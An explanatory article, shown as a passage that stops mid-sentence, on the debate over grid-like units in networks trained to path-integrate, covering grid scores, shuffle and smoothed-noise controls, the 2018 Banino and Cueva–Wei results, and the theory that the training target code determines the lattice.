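# The grid-cell controversy in trained networks and what it teaches about interpreting single units

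## Grid cells, path integration and how a unit gets called grid-like

Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves about. The places where one such cell fires form a triangular lattice across the floor, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Neuroscientists reported grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds the hippocampus, and they are usually thought to help the animal keep track of where it is. From 2018 on, several groups trained artificial neural networks to keep track of location on simulated walks in a small box, and reported units with much the same lattice. Other researchers replied that the lattice came from choices about architecture and training target and had little to do with the task itself. People who interpret single neurons in language models face the same difficulty, because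 a striking picture of one unit can support much less than it seems to.

The hippocampus also has spatial neurons, called place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described in 1971. A place cell fires in one location, or in a few with no evident pattern, so when it fires, the animal is probably near one of them. The firing of a single grid cell narrows down the animal's position less, because the cell fires at every point of its lattice.

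Path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning, means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks three metres north and four metres east in the dark ends up five metres from the start and can work out the way back without a landmark. Rats can do this too. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, cite behavioural studies in which rats foraged along random paths of one to three metres, without external cues, and then returned home in a straight line. Errors in each step accumulate, so the estimate gets worse with distance until a landmark corrects it.

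### What a model has to match

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four properties that a theory of grid cells should reproduce. First, each grid cell fires on a triangular lattice. Second, grid cells come in modules. The cells of a module share a spacing and an orientation, and their lattices are shifted copies of one another that together cover the whole floor. Third, an animal has several modules with different spacings. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, put the ratio between successive spacings at 1.2 to 1.5. Fourth, each module has a partner population of cells that fire on the same lattice but only while the animal faces a particular direction. A network with one triangular-looking unit reproduces only the first property.

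The shifted copies make grid cells useful for path integration. If the brain had only place cells with one field each, updating would be easy, because when the animal steps north, the cell for the spot one step north should fire next. But the brain would need a separate cell for every spot. If each cell had several scattered fields, the brain could use fewer cells, because a combination of active cells can mark a spot, but it would have to learn for each combination which one comes next after a step. In a grid module, each cell has a counterpart whose lattice is shifted one step north. When the animal steps north, that counterpart is the right one to activate, whichever of the first cell's fields the animal was in.

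Sharing a lattice makes a module's activity ambiguous about position. Two spots one lattice spacing apart produce the same activity in one cell and, because the other cells are shifted copies, in all of them. Modules with different spacings resolve most of this ambiguity. For example, along a line, a module that repeats every 30 cm and one that repeats every 42 cm realign only after 210 cm. Dorrell and Whittington conclude from the same ambiguity that the strict alignment within a module makes sense mainly as a device for path integration, because if the brain only had to encode position, rotating or rescaling some of the lattices would usually do better.

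Experiments on animals also link grid cells to path integration. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, but it destroys many other kinds of cell too. In the most precise intervention that Dorrell and Whittington cite, Gil and colleagues removed a type of glutamate receptor from the area. This disrupted the grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatially selective cells intact.

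### Networks built by hand

About a decade before anyone reported grid-like units in a trained network, theorists were building networks that had them by design. The most successful kind is the continuous attractor model. In Burak and Fiete's version, each unit in a square sheet of 128 by 128 inhibits a ring of units around it, and all units receive the same steady excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity is unstable and breaks up into separate blobs on a triangular lattice. At this stage the lattice is a pattern across the sheet of units, unrelated to positions in the room. The pattern is equally stable wherever it sits on the sheet, and this continuous range of stable states gives the model its name.

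To make the pattern follow the animal, Burak and Fiete gave each unit a preferred direction. A "north" unit receives extra input when the animal heads north, and its outgoing connections centre on a point a few units to the north of it in the sheet, so it pushes the blobs north. While the animal stands still, the pushes in different directions cancel. When it runs north, the north units push harder, and the whole pattern slides north at a speed proportional to the animal's. Each unit fires whenever a blob passes over it, and over a long run the places where the animal was when it fired form a lattice in the room.

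When Burak and Fiete fed the model a rat's recorded movements, its estimate of position drifted by less than 15 cm over some 260 metres and 20 minutes, compared with a lattice spacing of about 48 cm. Once they allowed for variable firing and a plausible range of settings, the distance over which the model stayed accurate fell to between 10 and 100 metres.

Recordings from brains have since confirmed some of the model's predictions. Sliding the repeating pattern by one spacing along either of two directions brings it back to where it began, so its possible positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once and found that the joint activity of a module lay on such a surface. Each cell kept its place on the torus from one environment to another and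 during sleep. In the model, the cells with both a lattice and a heading move the activity pattern. Dorrell and Whittington point to estimates of real connections, by Vollan and colleagues, that show the shift the model requires.

Burak and Fiete set the connections in their sheet of neurons to produce a grid pattern. Their model shows that a grid circuit can path-integrate, but not whether a system trained only to path-integrate, and free to find its own way of doing so, would develop grids. Trained networks looked like a way to test this.

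### The shared training setup

Most of the experiments follow one design, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe in its usual form. A program generates random walks through a square arena, 2.2 metres on a side. For each walk a recurrent network (one whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next) receives the starting position and after that only velocities. In the standard version the activity changes at each step by the rule

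$$g(t+1) = \sigma\big(W g(t) + I a(t) + b\big)$$

Here *g(t)* is the list of activities in the hidden layer at time *t*, and a unit is one entry in that list. The velocity is *a(t)*, and *W*, *I* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts. The function σ acts on each activity separately; a common choice replaces negative values with zero.

The network must output its position at every step in a form the experimenters choose, called the target code. The simplest target code is a pair of coordinates. Many studies instead use a bank of simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity around its own centre, and some add a suppressed ring around the bump. Training compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts *W*, *I* and *b* little by little to shrink the error. The training objective is everything this procedure minimises, namely the error in the target code plus any penalties, for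 example on large weights. "Trained to path-integrate" is therefore an incomplete description, because two networks can have the same task and different training objectives.

The units a network ends up with can also depend heavily on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), ten seeds of one model gave 30.0 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The same runs gave 299.4 place-like units on average, with a standard deviation of only 4.9. A count of grid-like units from a single run of that model would therefore be a very unreliable estimate of its average.

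### The grid score, step by step

After training, experimenters run the network on long walks that cover the arena, divide the floor into small squares, and average each unit's activity within each square to get the unit's rate map. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a 32 by 32 array of squares. Neuroscientists make the same kind of map for a living cell by dividing the number of spikes in each square by the time the animal spent there.

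The next step is to compute the map's spatial autocorrelogram, which compares the map with shifted copies of itself. Each point corresponds to a shift of a particular distance and direction, and its value is the correlation between the map and the shifted copy where they overlap. The centre always has the value 1, because an unshifted copy matches perfectly. If the map holds a triangular lattice, six peaks surround the centre, one for each of the six shortest shifts that realign the lattice with itself. The autocorrelogram does not depend on the lattice's absolute position, so all the cells of a module should give roughly the same picture.

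Now cut out a ring that contains the six peaks and excludes the central one. Turn a copy of the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate it with the original each time. A triangular lattice matches well at 60 and 120 degrees. At the other three angles its peaks land in the gaps. The usual formula, which both *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* and *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* give for recordings from animals, is

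$$\text{grid score} = \min(c_{60}, c_{120}) - \max(c_{30}, c_{90}, c_{150})$$

where *c* is the correlation at the angle in the subscript. Take a unit with correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 at 60 and 120 degrees, and of −0.30, −0.20 and −0.35 at 30, 90 and 150. The lower of the first pair is 0.65, the highest of the other three is −0.20, and the score is 0.65 − (−0.20) = 0.85.

Using the worst value on each side is less strict than it looks, because two of the five correlations nearly repeat others. Sliding a copy of the rate map to the left gives the same overlap as sliding it equally far to the right, so every autocorrelogram matches itself after half a turn. The correlations at 60 and 120 degrees should therefore be equal, as should those at 30 and 150. Small gaps like the one between 0.70 and 0.65 come from rotating a picture made of square pixels.

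Some networks produce square lattices, which score low on this formula. The 90-degree score for these lattices is the lower of the correlations at 90 and 180 degrees minus the highest of those at 45, 135 and 225 degrees. Because of the half-turn match, the correlation at 180 degrees is close to 1 for any map, so in practice the lower value is the 90-degree correlation.

Weber and Sprekeler (2019), in *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes*, scored artificial firing patterns to find out what the values mean. Perfect grids scored about 1.5 and randomly placed fields about −0.5. Moving each field slightly off its lattice point barely changes the score, because the autocorrelogram averages over the whole map and its six peaks only blur. Shearing the lattice, which is common in real grids, doesn't change the score up to a point, but then the score drops sharply. Schaeffer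 and colleagues add that a unit can score high if it has triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern, so they treat the number of units above a threshold as an upper bound on the number that are really grid-like.

Laboratories also compute the score differently, so a grid score of 0.4 means little unless the method is reported with it. Savelli, Luck and Knierim (2017), in *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries*, stretch a distorted map back into shape before scoring it. The procedure in *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* computes the score over several rings and keeps the highest, which can raise the score but never lower it, for noise as much as for grids.

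### Thresholds and noise controls

Calling a unit grid-like requires choosing a minimum grid score. Weber and Sprekeler found fixed thresholds from 0 to 0.75 in the literature, and the choice can greatly change how many units qualify. In one network from *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, 58 units passed at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at 0.1. The larger count includes units whose lattices bend near the walls.

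A more principled approach is to ask what scores chance would produce, which for living cells usually means shuffling the data. The two-photon study shuffled each cell's data a thousand times, shifting the cell's activity in time relative to the animal's path by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, so that the activity no longer matched the places where it had occurred. A cell counted as a grid cell if its real score exceeded a threshold set by the shuffled scores. Savelli and colleagues object that such a shuffle removes all relation between firing and place. They argue that beating it is evidence that a cell has some spatial tuning, but doesn't show whether that tuning is a grid.

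Barry and Burgess proposed a more demanding shuffle in *To be a Grid Cell* (2017). It keeps the blobs in a rate map more or less intact and scatters them at random over the floor, to test how often a random arrangement of those blobs looks like a lattice. Banino and colleagues applied it to every unit of their network and found the score that 95% of each unit's shuffled maps fell below. The average over units was 0.37, which reflects the blobs in their particular network. In *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, which used a different shuffling procedure, the same percentile of 115,000 shuffled scores from mice was about 0.47. Yet *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) uses 0.37 as a fixed cut-off to count grid cells in new networks.

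Which cells count as grid cells depends on the score used, even with a good shuffle. Weber and Sprekeler applied two scores, the standard one and their own, to 619 recordings from rat cortex and gave each cell its own threshold from shuffled data. The standard score identified 170 grid cells and theirs identified 196, but only 116 cells passed both.

Artificial networks allow a cruder control that is harder to dispute. A researcher can fill a map with random numbers, blur it until it has blobs of about the right size, and compute its grid score, all without any task or training. Blurring gives the blobs a typical size and spacing, and only a few fit in a small arena, so six of them sometimes surround a seventh fairly evenly. Schaeffer and colleagues compare trained networks with blurred noise that has been cut off below a threshold, and other researchers compared the 2018 results with similar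 maps. Untrained networks are a useful second control because they keep any regularity that comes from the architecture.

Even when the false-alarm rate per map is low, searching through many maps is likely to produce false alarms. If one noise map in a thousand passes the threshold, and a network has 4,096 units that are each an independent noise map, the chance that none passes is $0.999^{4096}$, or about 1.7%. So there is a 98% chance of at least one "grid-like" unit, and about four on average. With 512 units, the chance of at least one is still about 40%. A 95th-percentile threshold lets through one shuffled map in twenty by construction, so in a layer of 512 such units, about 26 would pass by chance.

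Real units share inputs and connections, so they are not independent, and the 98% would come out differently. The expected number would still be four, because averages add up whether or not the units are independent. Picking the best of ten seeds, or the ring that gives the highest score, widens the search further. A figure showing the few top-scoring units out of thousands would therefore be expected to look grid-like whether or not the network had learned a lattice.

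### Four claims

Papers on grid-like units tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

A *description* claims that a particular unit has a particular tuning. The unit's rate map and score are the right evidence for it, provided that the map stays the same on new walks. Savelli and colleagues, for instance, required a cell to pass in at least 95 of 100 resampled versions of its data. A description can be true even if the tuning arose by chance, because a unit whose blobs happened to fall into a lattice has that lattice every time the network runs.

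*Prevalence* is the claim that such units are more common than expected by chance. When many units are scored, some will score highly by chance, so pictures of the best ones are almost no evidence of prevalence. Supporting the claim requires a count of such units, or preferably the full distribution of scores, compared with results from a noise control scored the same way.

Counting grid-like units is not enough to establish their *origin*, that is, to show that the task produced them, because a network may have many lattices that come from its target code or its architecture. Experimenters have to vary one ingredient at a time, over several seeds, and see when the lattices disappear. If the network tracks position just as well with a different target code but has no grids, then path integration alone did not produce the original ones.

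*Function* is the claim that the network uses the units. The standard evidence is a removal test, in which the experimenter silences chosen units and measures how much performance drops. The test needs a comparison with silencing the same number of other units, because removing a quarter of any layer may hurt performance. A null result is also hard to interpret, since the remaining units may carry the same information. The receptor experiment by Gil and colleagues is roughly the equivalent in animals, and it is persuasive because it left other spatial cells working.

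## The first two trained networks with grid-like units, 2018

Ila Fiete, who co-developed the hand-built attractor model, was also among the first to train a network on a navigation problem. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) gave a recurrent network noisy readings of a simulated rat's speed and heading. When the rat touched a wall, which happened rarely, the network also received the rat's distance and angle to that wall. The hidden layer had 256 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, each with a memory cell and learned gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. The target code was a pair of coordinates.

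In a familiar room, the trained network located the rat about as well as a near-optimal statistical estimator given the same noisy data and an exact plan of the walls. In rooms with unfamiliar shapes, its error was only about 50% higher than that of an estimator given the shape. Some of its units resembled place cells, with maps that were stable within a room but differed between rooms. Kanitscheider and Fiete reported no grid cells, and mentioned grid-like responses only as a possible result of adding biological constraints, such as a ban on negative activity.

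This is weaker evidence against grids than it may seem. The paper showed maps of only a few typical units and gave no grid scores, so a lattice could have gone unnoticed. The wall contacts also made the task easier than pure path integration. Still, the network localised very well and the researchers noticed no lattice, which casts some doubt on the idea that the task alone requires grids.

### Square lattices in a square room

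Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, reported the first lattices in a network trained to navigate. Their network had only 100 recurrent units. It received speed and heading and had to output x and y coordinates. The summed input $x_i$ of each unit changed over time according to

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W^{\text{rec}}_{ij} u_j + \sum_k W^{\text{in}}_{ik} I_k + b_i + \xi_i, \qquad u_i = \tanh(x_i)$$

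The first term makes the input decay, the two sums add the other units' activity and the velocity signals, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The function tanh maps the result to a value between −1 and 1, so a unit's activity can be negative.

Training minimised the error in the coordinates plus two penalties. One was on large input and output weights. The other, which they called a metabolic cost, was on the average squared activity of the units:

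$$R = \frac{1}{NTM}\sum_{i,t,m} u_i(t,m)^2$$

with *N* units, *T* time steps and *M* walks. They also set the speed input to zero for much of the time, for example 90% of it, which forced the network to hold a position in memory while noise disturbed it.

After training, some units had several round or elliptical fields on a regular lattice. The lattice was usually rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular arenas. Real grid cells typically have triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have experienced rooms of many shapes, and that a rat raised in a single square room might have square lattices. They acknowledged that the network lattices repeated only a few times across the arena and lacked the variety of spacings found in animals.

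Other units resembled different types of cells in the entorhinal cortex. Border units were active along one wall, and band-like units were active in stripes, usually parallel to a wall. Most of the rest had stable but irregular activity maps. The border units appeared early in training and the grid-like units later. This roughly matches the order in young rats, whose border cells are present at about two weeks and whose grid cells mature at about four.

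Cueva and Wei described these types by looking at the maps, without a grid score or a noise control. But they printed the maps of all 100 units, so readers could judge the whole population. When they left out either the noise or the metabolic cost, the lattices did not appear.

Cueva and Wei concluded that the cell types of the entorhinal cortex may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a recurrent circuit. Their own controls suggest a narrower conclusion, because networks that did not develop lattices were trained to report the same coordinates. The task produced lattices only in combination with noise and a penalty on activity, and the arena's walls influenced the lattices' shape. The walls also helped the network keep track of position. Its error stayed stable on walks much longer than those in training, but only because it had learned to correct its estimate from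 the way the simulated rat turned near a wall. When the rat did not encounter walls, the squared error grew steadily.

### DeepMind's network and its navigating agent

The same year, *Nature* published the report that made the subject famous, by Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London. In their network, an LSTM layer of 128 units received the simulated rat's speed and turning and fed a linear layer of 512 units, each of which computed a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs. The linear layer drove the outputs, which had to match 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells (cells that fire when the animal faces a particular way). During training, a procedure called dropout silenced a random half of the linear layer at every time step, so that the output could not depend on any one unit.

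The grid-like units were in the linear layer, which has no connections among its own units and does not feed back into the LSTM. So the LSTM added up the movements, and the linear layer, where the lattices appeared, translated the result into the target code. In the attractor model, by contrast, the grid units do the path integration themselves.

After a 15-second walk, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 linear units (25.2%) as grid-like because their scores exceeded 0.37, the threshold from the field shuffle. Of the same 512 units, 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells, with some overlap between types. The spacings of the grid-like units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio between neighbouring clusters was about 1.5, within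 the range reported for rats. In a circular arena, the spacings formed two clusters, with a ratio of 1.66.

The DeepMind researchers retrained the network 100 times with different seeds and found grid-like units every time, making up 23% of the layer on average (standard deviation 2.8 percentage points). They found none without dropout and called such regularisation critical, a claim that later experiments revisited. They also wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", but "generic" fits poorly with a network that needed dropout and had simulated place cells as its target. DeepMind's announcement said the units "spontaneously emerged within the network", and Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* called them "surprisingly similar" to the brain's.

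In the second half of the *Nature* paper, the grid network was part of an agent that learned by trial and error to find a hidden goal. A vision module occasionally corrected the grid network's estimate of position. A second LSTM chose the agent's actions based on images, the current activity of the linear layer, and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. Comparing the two patterns was meant to give the distance and direction to the goal. In one test, the experimenters replaced the stored pattern with one from another location, and the agent went straight to that location and circled it, even though the goal wasn't there.

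Banino and colleagues compared this agent with one that received ideal place-cell activity instead and with a standard agent that had neither code. The scores are average points per episode, with 10 points for each arrival at the goal.

| Environment | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | Standard agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square arena | 289 | 238 | – | – |
| Maze of rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
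| Maze with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze with changing doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |

Episodes in the larger maze lasted more than twice as long, so its scores can't be compared with those in the other rows. The human practiced for ten episodes in each environment, far less than the agents trained.

These margins are large, but they reflect the activity of the whole linear layer. Banino and colleagues called this activity the "grid code" for brevity, although only 21.4% of the agent's linear units were classified as grid-like in the open arena. The comparison shows that the learned code was more useful to this agent than the place codes they tried, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from grid-like firing.

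### The comparison with smoothed noise

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) tested the lattices more strictly in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They built random maps by adding up waves of random strength, each at least 16 pixels long, and cropped the result to 40 by 40 pixels, so at most two and a half cycles fit across a map. A few units in Banino's network had high scores, but the distribution of scores across all its units was indistinguishable from that of the random maps.

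Banino and colleagues had their own controls, and a quarter of their units scored above 0.37, a threshold that only 5% of shuffled maps reach. The comparison with smoothed noise probably gives a different result because the two controls preserve different features of the maps. The field shuffle lets blobs bunch together or leave gaps, whereas smoothing tends to keep the peaks of noise apart, which already makes the maps somewhat lattice-like. If the units and the smoothed noise have the same distribution of scores, roughly a quarter of the noise maps would also score above 0.37.

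The second control in the *Nature* paper was a set of 500 untrained networks, whose 95th percentile was lower than the shuffle's. But an untrained network can't keep track of position, so its activity is probably only loosely tied to place, and its maps may lack well-formed blobs. This makes it a poor substitute for a trained network with smooth spatial maps but no lattices.

The 100 retrainings guard against a lucky random seed, but they do not help rule out noise either. If each of 512 units passed independently with a probability of 23%, the share passing would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, not far below the observed 2.8. A fixed false-alarm rate would therefore give nearly as steady a result as a real effect.

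Sorscher and colleagues also let the simulated animal walk out of the arena through a removed wall. The activity of Banino's network usually froze at the values it had at the boundary. Real grid cells keep firing at new places beyond a removed wall, and so would the units of an attractor sheet, because its pattern can keep sliding indefinitely. The network had evidently learned to report positions within one particular box rather than to add up movements in a way that works anywhere. The agent's success in a larger maze doesn't contradict this, because the agent could see where it was.

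Pictures of the best units could not have revealed either problem. The main figure of the *Nature* paper showed a handful of examples, though a supplementary figure showed all 512 maps. From these, Sorscher and colleagues picked the 25 with the highest scores and placed them beside the 25 most grid-like cells from each of two sets of brain recordings. Banino's units look less regular, which is fair evidence that they match the brain imperfectly. But the comparison doesn't test whether the units are more grid-like than chance would produce, because the 25 best of 512 noise maps would look grid-like too. Rate maps also stop at the arena's walls, so they could not have shown what happened outside it.

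### Grid-like units without path integration

Grid-like maps also appeared in networks that did not path-integrate. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a network to identify its location from a single camera image of a room. The network had no velocity input and no memory, so it could not track its position by adding up movements. Some of its units still had grid-like maps. A version with an added LSTM, which received a sequence of images, had square lattices.

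They then turned to handwritten digits and small photographs, which have nothing to do with places. A standard algorithm laid the images out on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and the network had to report each image's position on that plane. The resulting units were active in scattered spots, which Li and colleagues described as "non-grid spot-like firing patterns". This result falls well short of the claim in their title.

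In their interpretation, "grid cells serve as a universal neural representation" that is useful for many tasks. If so, networks with lattices should perform better than networks without them, but the experiments show little sign of this. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network reached a very low error with no apparent grid. The network with square lattices learned faster and ended with a lower error than Banino's, although it had the advantage of receiving images.

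The other reading is that the criterion was lax. Li and colleagues scored maps by subtracting the average correlation at 30, 90 and 150 degrees from the average at 60 and 120. The usual formula subtracts the highest of the first three from the lower of the other two, so it can never give a higher score than theirs. They also kept whichever ring gave the best score, and they showed a few example units without a count or a noise control. Under those conditions, grid-like units could be found in almost anything with smooth maps.

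A lax criterion is enough to explain the spots in the image networks, but it may not fully explain the camera network's results. All these networks had to produce Banino's target code, a set of bumps scattered over a plane, and that code may create lattices whatever the input is. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, broad bumps favour square lattices, while triangular lattices require bumps with a ring of suppression around them and a constraint that activity cannot be negative. The published examples are not enough to distinguish the effect of a lax criterion from that of the target code, but path integration was unnecessary in either case.

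Li and colleagues also retrained Banino's network with two learning rates (the size of each training step) and two limits on how far a single error signal could change the weights, keeping the task and architecture the same. Only the lower rate with the stricter limit, the combination used in the *Nature* paper, produced triangular lattices. With the higher rate, square lattices began to appear.

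### What is left of the four claims

Of the two papers' claims, the descriptions of the units hold up best. Cueva and Wei's units did have the rectangular lattices shown in their figures, and Banino's 129 units did score above the threshold of 0.37. Banino and colleagues also compared each unit's map two-thirds of the way through training with its map at the end, and found that the grid-like units had kept theirs. It is debatable whether a map that barely passes the threshold should be called "grid-like".

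Banino's network has not been shown to produce grid-like units more often than chance. They were more common than in maps of scattered blobs, but not more common than in smoothed noise, which is the more relevant comparison because the network's maps are smooth. Whether grid-like units exceed chance in Cueva and Wei's network is unknown, since they reported neither a count nor a control. However, the shape of their lattices depended on the arena, which is hard to attribute to chance.

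Learning to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells, contrary to the claim that drew attention. In the groups' own experiments, the lattices vanished without a metabolic cost in one case and without dropout in the other.

There is some evidence that the grid-like units served a function, but only from the navigating agent. When Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the stored goal pattern, the agent averaged 126.1 points. It averaged 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter instead, sparing the strongly directional units, and 151.7 when they silenced the same number of units that had several patchy fields but low grid scores. This last result makes it less likely that any unit with many fields would have mattered as much. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, in a single agent chosen for its performance, and Banino and colleagues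 called the effect relatively mild. The units with high grid scores therefore mattered somewhat more than others to that agent's memory of its goal. That can be true even if smoothed noise would have produced just as many units with equally high scores.

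## Why the training target decides which pattern appears

Banino's network and Cueva and Wei's network both learned to track position, yet the first had ragged, partly triangular maps and the second had rectangular lattices. An explanation grew out of an older model that did no path integration. In that model, which Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, described, a single output unit received input from 625 simulated place cells while a virtual animal wandered around a square. The connection from each place cell changed according to Oja's rule:

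$$\Delta J_i = \varepsilon\,(\psi\, r_i - \psi^2 J_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the activity of place cell *i*, $J_i$ is the strength of its connection to the output unit, ψ is the output unit's activity and ε is the learning rate. The first term strengthens connections from place cells that are active together with the output unit, and the second stops the connections from growing without limit. With this rule, the unit learns to compute the first principal component of its input, the weighted sum that varies the most.

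The unit developed a square lattice. Over about 1,500 simulations, it averaged 0.30 on the 60-degree grid score and 0.73 on the 90-degree score. When Dordek and colleagues did not allow negative connections, the lattice became triangular, and the averages changed to 1.07 on the 60-degree score and 0.07 on the 90-degree score. They used the same lenient formula as Li and colleagues, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter. They justified the constraint by noting that most real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory.

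The input also had to average to zero. Plain Gaussian place cells, whose activity is a simple bump, did not produce triangular lattices even with the constraint. Lattices did appear when the bumps had a ring of suppression around them, or when the model used the rate of change of plain bumps or subtracted a running average from them. The unit never received a velocity signal, so it could not have been path-integrating.

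Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, recognised that networks trained to path-integrate must solve much the same problem in their last step, and extended the analysis to those networks. The 2023 paper that compared Banino's units with smoothed noise developed the analysis further.

### From a target code to a set of waves

In each of these networks, the last step multiplies the activity of a hidden layer by a set of output weights, and the result has to match the target code. Let *P* be a table of the target, with one row for each location on the floor and one column for each simulated place cell. Let *g* be the rate map of one hidden unit, written as a list of its activity at every location and scaled so that the squares add up to 1. If this unit had to reproduce the whole target alone, the best output weights would be $g^{T}P$, and the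 remaining error would be

$$\lVert P - g\,g^{T}P\rVert^2 = \lVert P\rVert^2 - g^{T} C\, g, \qquad C = PP^{T}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the target, so the best map maximizes $g^{T}Cg$.

The matrix *C* measures how similar the target code is at any two locations. Its entry for locations *x* and *x′* is the sum, over all place cells, of each cell's activity at *x* times its activity at *x′*. Multiplying a map by *C* usually changes the map's shape. The eigenvectors of *C* are the maps that are only rescaled, and the scaling factor for each is its eigenvalue. $g^{T}Cg$ is largest when *g* is an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is also the first principal component of the target.

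Now suppose that the place cells cover the floor evenly and all have the same shape of bump. The similarity of two locations then depends only on the displacement between them. Multiplying a map by *C* replaces the value at each location with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere, much as a blur filter treats a photograph. Blurring a pattern of smooth, regular stripes changes their contrast but not their width or direction. The eigenvectors of *C* are therefore striped patterns, or plane waves. (This is exact on an endless floor, or on one where the animal leaves by one wall and returns by the opposite one, and approximate in a real box.)

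A wave's frequency *k* is 2π divided by its wavelength, in radians per metre. Its eigenvalue is the place-cell bump's power at that frequency, which is the square of the amount of that wave needed to build the bump. If the bump is round, the power doesn't depend on the wave's direction, so all waves of the best wavelength have the same eigenvalue. They form a ring on a chart of frequencies with one axis for each dimension of the floor. Any mixture of them reproduces the target equally well, and most mixtures are irregular.

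Learning can be described in the same terms. For a single unit, following the gradient gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\lambda g + C g$$

where λ keeps the total activity fixed. Activity at one location encourages activity at locations with a similar target code and discourages it where the similarity is negative. Starting from small random activity, the waves with the largest eigenvalues grow fastest and take over. Blobs form in the same way on Burak and Fiete's sheet of neurons. Sorscher and colleagues proved that, with a ban on negative activity and one further constraint, the two systems have the same stable patterns.

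Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the comparison is limited because the pattern forms in different places. In the attractor model it forms across a sheet of neurons, whose size stays the same wherever the animal goes, whereas in the theory of the trained networks it forms across the floor of the room, so the room's size and shape can affect the lattice. Real grid cells keep their lattices in familiar rooms of different sizes.

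### A worked example with widths of 12 and 24 cm

The power of a plain Gaussian bump of width *s* at spatial frequency *k* is proportional to $e^{-s^2k^2}$, which is largest at *k* = 0 for any width. A wave of zero frequency is a flat map, with the same activity everywhere, so a single unit trained on plain Gaussian targets should not develop a lattice.

A centre-surround target can behave differently. The difference of Gaussians (DoG) subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one with the same centre *c*:

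$$p(x) = a_1 e^{-|x-c|^2/2s_1^2} - a_2 e^{-|x-c|^2/2s_2^2}$$

Let the widths $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 12 and 24 cm. We still have to choose the heights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and this choice matters a great deal.

Suppose first that the two bumps have equal volume. In two dimensions, a bump that is twice as wide has four times the volume at the same height, so the narrow bump must be four times as tall. The excitation and suppression then cancel on average, which leaves no power at zero frequency. The amount of each wave in the target is proportional to

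$$e^{-s_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-s_2^2k^2/2}$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$k^2 = \frac{4\ln(s_2/s_1)}{s_2^2 - s_1^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.693}{0.0576 - 0.0144} \approx 64.2$$

So *k* is about 8.0 radians per metre, which is a wavelength of 78 cm. In a triangular lattice, the crests of each wave run along rows of lattice points, so the wavelength is the distance between neighbouring rows. That distance is √3/2 times the distance between neighbouring points, so the lattice spacing is about 91 cm.

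If the bumps instead have equal height, they cancel exactly at the centre, and the wide bump is larger everywhere else. The "place cell" is therefore never excited, only suppressed in a broad ring around its centre. No excitation balances this suppression, so most of the power is at zero frequency and no lattice is expected. The equal-height target has no power at 8.0 radians per metre, where the equal-volume target has the most.

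The table gives the power of each target as a percentage of its own maximum.

| Frequency (radians per metre) | Wavelength | Plain Gaussian, 12 cm | DoG, equal volume | DoG, equal height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flat | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 157 cm | 79% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 79 cm | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 12 | 52 cm | 13% | 51% | 1% |
| 16 | 39 cm | 3% | 11% | under 1% |

The same calculation shows that the power peaks away from zero frequency only if the narrow bump is between about 2.8 and 16 times as tall as the wide one. Near the upper limit, the ring shrinks towards zero frequency and the waves become too long for the room. If a paper describes its target as a "difference of Gaussians" without giving the heights, readers therefore can't tell whether the theory predicts a lattice.

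The 2023 paper used a difference of softmaxes (DoS), which takes care of the heights automatically:
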